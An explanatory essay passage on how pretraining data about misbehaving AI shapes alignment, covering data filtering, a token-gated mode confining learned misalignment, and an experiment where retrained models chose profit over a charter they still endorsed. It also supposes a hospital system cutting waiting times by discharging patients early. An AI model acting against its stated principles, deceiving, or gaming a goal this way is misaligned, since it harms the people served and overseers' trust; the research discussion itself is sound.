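Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was less misaligned after post-training than their baseline. OpenAI found that such documents sometimes led to better behaviour than good examples did. But this doesn't hold for all unwanted content, since filtering out medical words made it easier to teach Rathi and Radford's models to refuse medical questions. Keeping bad examples seems most useful when the unwanted behaviour uses ordinary words, as insults and lies do.

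Developers may be able to keep the examples and limit their influence. Young and others at the research group Geodesic trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents that describe AI systems as misaligned. The model saw these documents only in a special mode, which a dedicated token switches on. The misalignment it learned was largely confined to that mode, so the model could learn what misbehaviour looks like without adopting it as its normal behaviour.

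### Few dispositions, or unformed ones

The filtered model of Tice and colleagues gives some idea of how a model with few learned dispositions behaves. It took a personality test in which it had to answer as an AI system. In one question, a person asks whether it is all right to destroy someone's business in revenge, and two of the four possible replies are malicious. The filtered model's answers were closer to random than the baseline's, and it scored worse on three dark traits, including psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it poorly understood how an AI system should behave.

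Choosing at random isn't safe when half of the options are malicious. The same model did better than the baseline on the questions about misaligned actions, so removing discussion of AI from its training data had opposite effects on the two tests. Only that discussion was missing, and the data still included a great deal of text about people. A model trained without any human text would lack far more of what it needs to answer such questions well, or even to understand them.

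An unformed model's dispositions then depend heavily on its next training. Baines and colleagues ran a version of the ship experiment with reinforcement learning, using tasks in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same answer, so the rewards favoured neither motive. Both the model that had read about the charter and the one that hadn't came to prefer profit when the two conflicted. The model that had read about the charter followed it only about 8 points more often, compared with 34 points when the training used supervised examples instead of rewards. When training fits two rules equally well, a model may simply learn the easier one.

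An unformed model could be an advantage to a careful developer, because there would be fewer bad dispositions to undo. A fairly small amount of well-chosen text might also have a large effect, as good examples added late in training did for Tice and colleagues. With an open-weight model, however, the next person to train it may not be careful. A useful assistant also has to learn human language at some point, and it will pick up human attitudes along with the language. Even the old books and newspapers used to train talkie contain the attitudes of their period.

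### Knowing what people value

Another argument is that a model needs to understand people to treat them well. Suppose a hospital asks a system to shorten waiting times. The system could do this by sending patients home too early. A person would see at once that the hospital doesn't want this, but nobody can list every such exception in advance. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that written goals always leave out things we care about, and they don't see how a machine could fill the gaps without some model of people.

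Anthropic has taken the opposite approach. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character it wants its models to have, Anthropic expects Claude to use human concepts by default because Claude learned from human text. The company also suggests that some human-like qualities may be desirable in themselves.

Knowing what people value doesn't make someone respect it. A swindler, for example, can understand loneliness very well and use that understanding to exploit lonely people. In the ship experiment, the retrained model could still explain and endorse the charter while it chose profit. Many tasks require knowledge of human values, but that knowledge doesn't guarantee good conduct, and it also helps a model disposed to deceive.

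How much this matters depends on the task. A proof checker needs no knowledge of people to tell whether a proof is correct, so a system that only proves theorems may not need any either, but the hospital's system does. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well or not at all, and should decide which early. Lee and colleagues' plan to train on abstract data and then teach word meanings from a small body of selected text falls between the two. A model trained this way would learn enough about people to lose the benefit of an independent check on its work, and perhaps too little to interpret what the hospital meant.
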